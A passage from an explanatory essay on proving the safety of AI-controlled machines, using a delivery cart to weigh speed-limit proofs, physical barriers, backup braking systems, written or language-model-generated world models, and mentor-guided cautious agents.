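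A weaker statement can be useful if it limits the damage. For example, we could prove that the cart's software never commands a speed above 1 metre per second. A collision at that speed releases a quarter of the energy of one at 2 metres per second. The proof doesn't require a model of the floor, but it also doesn't show that the cart will miss the shelf or stay below 1 metre per second on a slope.

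Restricting the domain works best when a physical barrier enforces it. A fence around the wet patch keeps the cart out whatever the model predicts. If the agent has to keep itself inside the tested area, it needs a proof that its actions won't take it outside, and that proof again depends on the dynamics.

For the third choice, Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup system that can bring the machine to a safe state, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. The backup needs its own assumption about the world, but this can be much weaker than an accurate model. Suppose the engineers can vouch that the brake slows the cart by at least 0.2 metres per second each second, even on ice. At that rate, the cart needs 10 metres to stop from 2 metres per second and 2.5 metres from 1 metre per second, so it must stay far from the shelf or drive slowly. A monitor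 might allow it to go closer when test braking shows good grip, but the tests can't reveal a wet patch further along.

People can also write the model the proof relies on and leave the neural network to propose plans. Wang and colleagues observe that a physics simulator can come with explicit conditions for its validity, whereas a learned simulator depends on assumptions about its data and how well it generalizes. Language models may reduce the work of writing the model. Delgrange proposes having a language model write a short program as a world model after a few observations in a new environment, then revise it when a verifier finds a problem. People can read such a program and question its assumptions. However, the verifier checks the program against the specification, so only further observations can show whether the program describes the environment.

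Declining to act is safe for a parked cart, but not for a car in the fast lane or a robot holding a pan of hot oil. Before starting a task where simply stopping could cause harm, the agent needs a proven way to stop safely. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour so that a cautious agent doesn't have to reject everything, but the agent then relies on the mentor's judgement instead of a proof.

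These choices work well together for the cart, where a neural network can propose the route while a speed limit, a written braking rule and a weak but credible limit on brake failure support the proof. A robot that cooks in unfamiliar kitchens has no comparable rule for everything it might touch. It can prove limits on the speed and force of its commands, but it must leave many tasks to a person or do them without a proof of safety.
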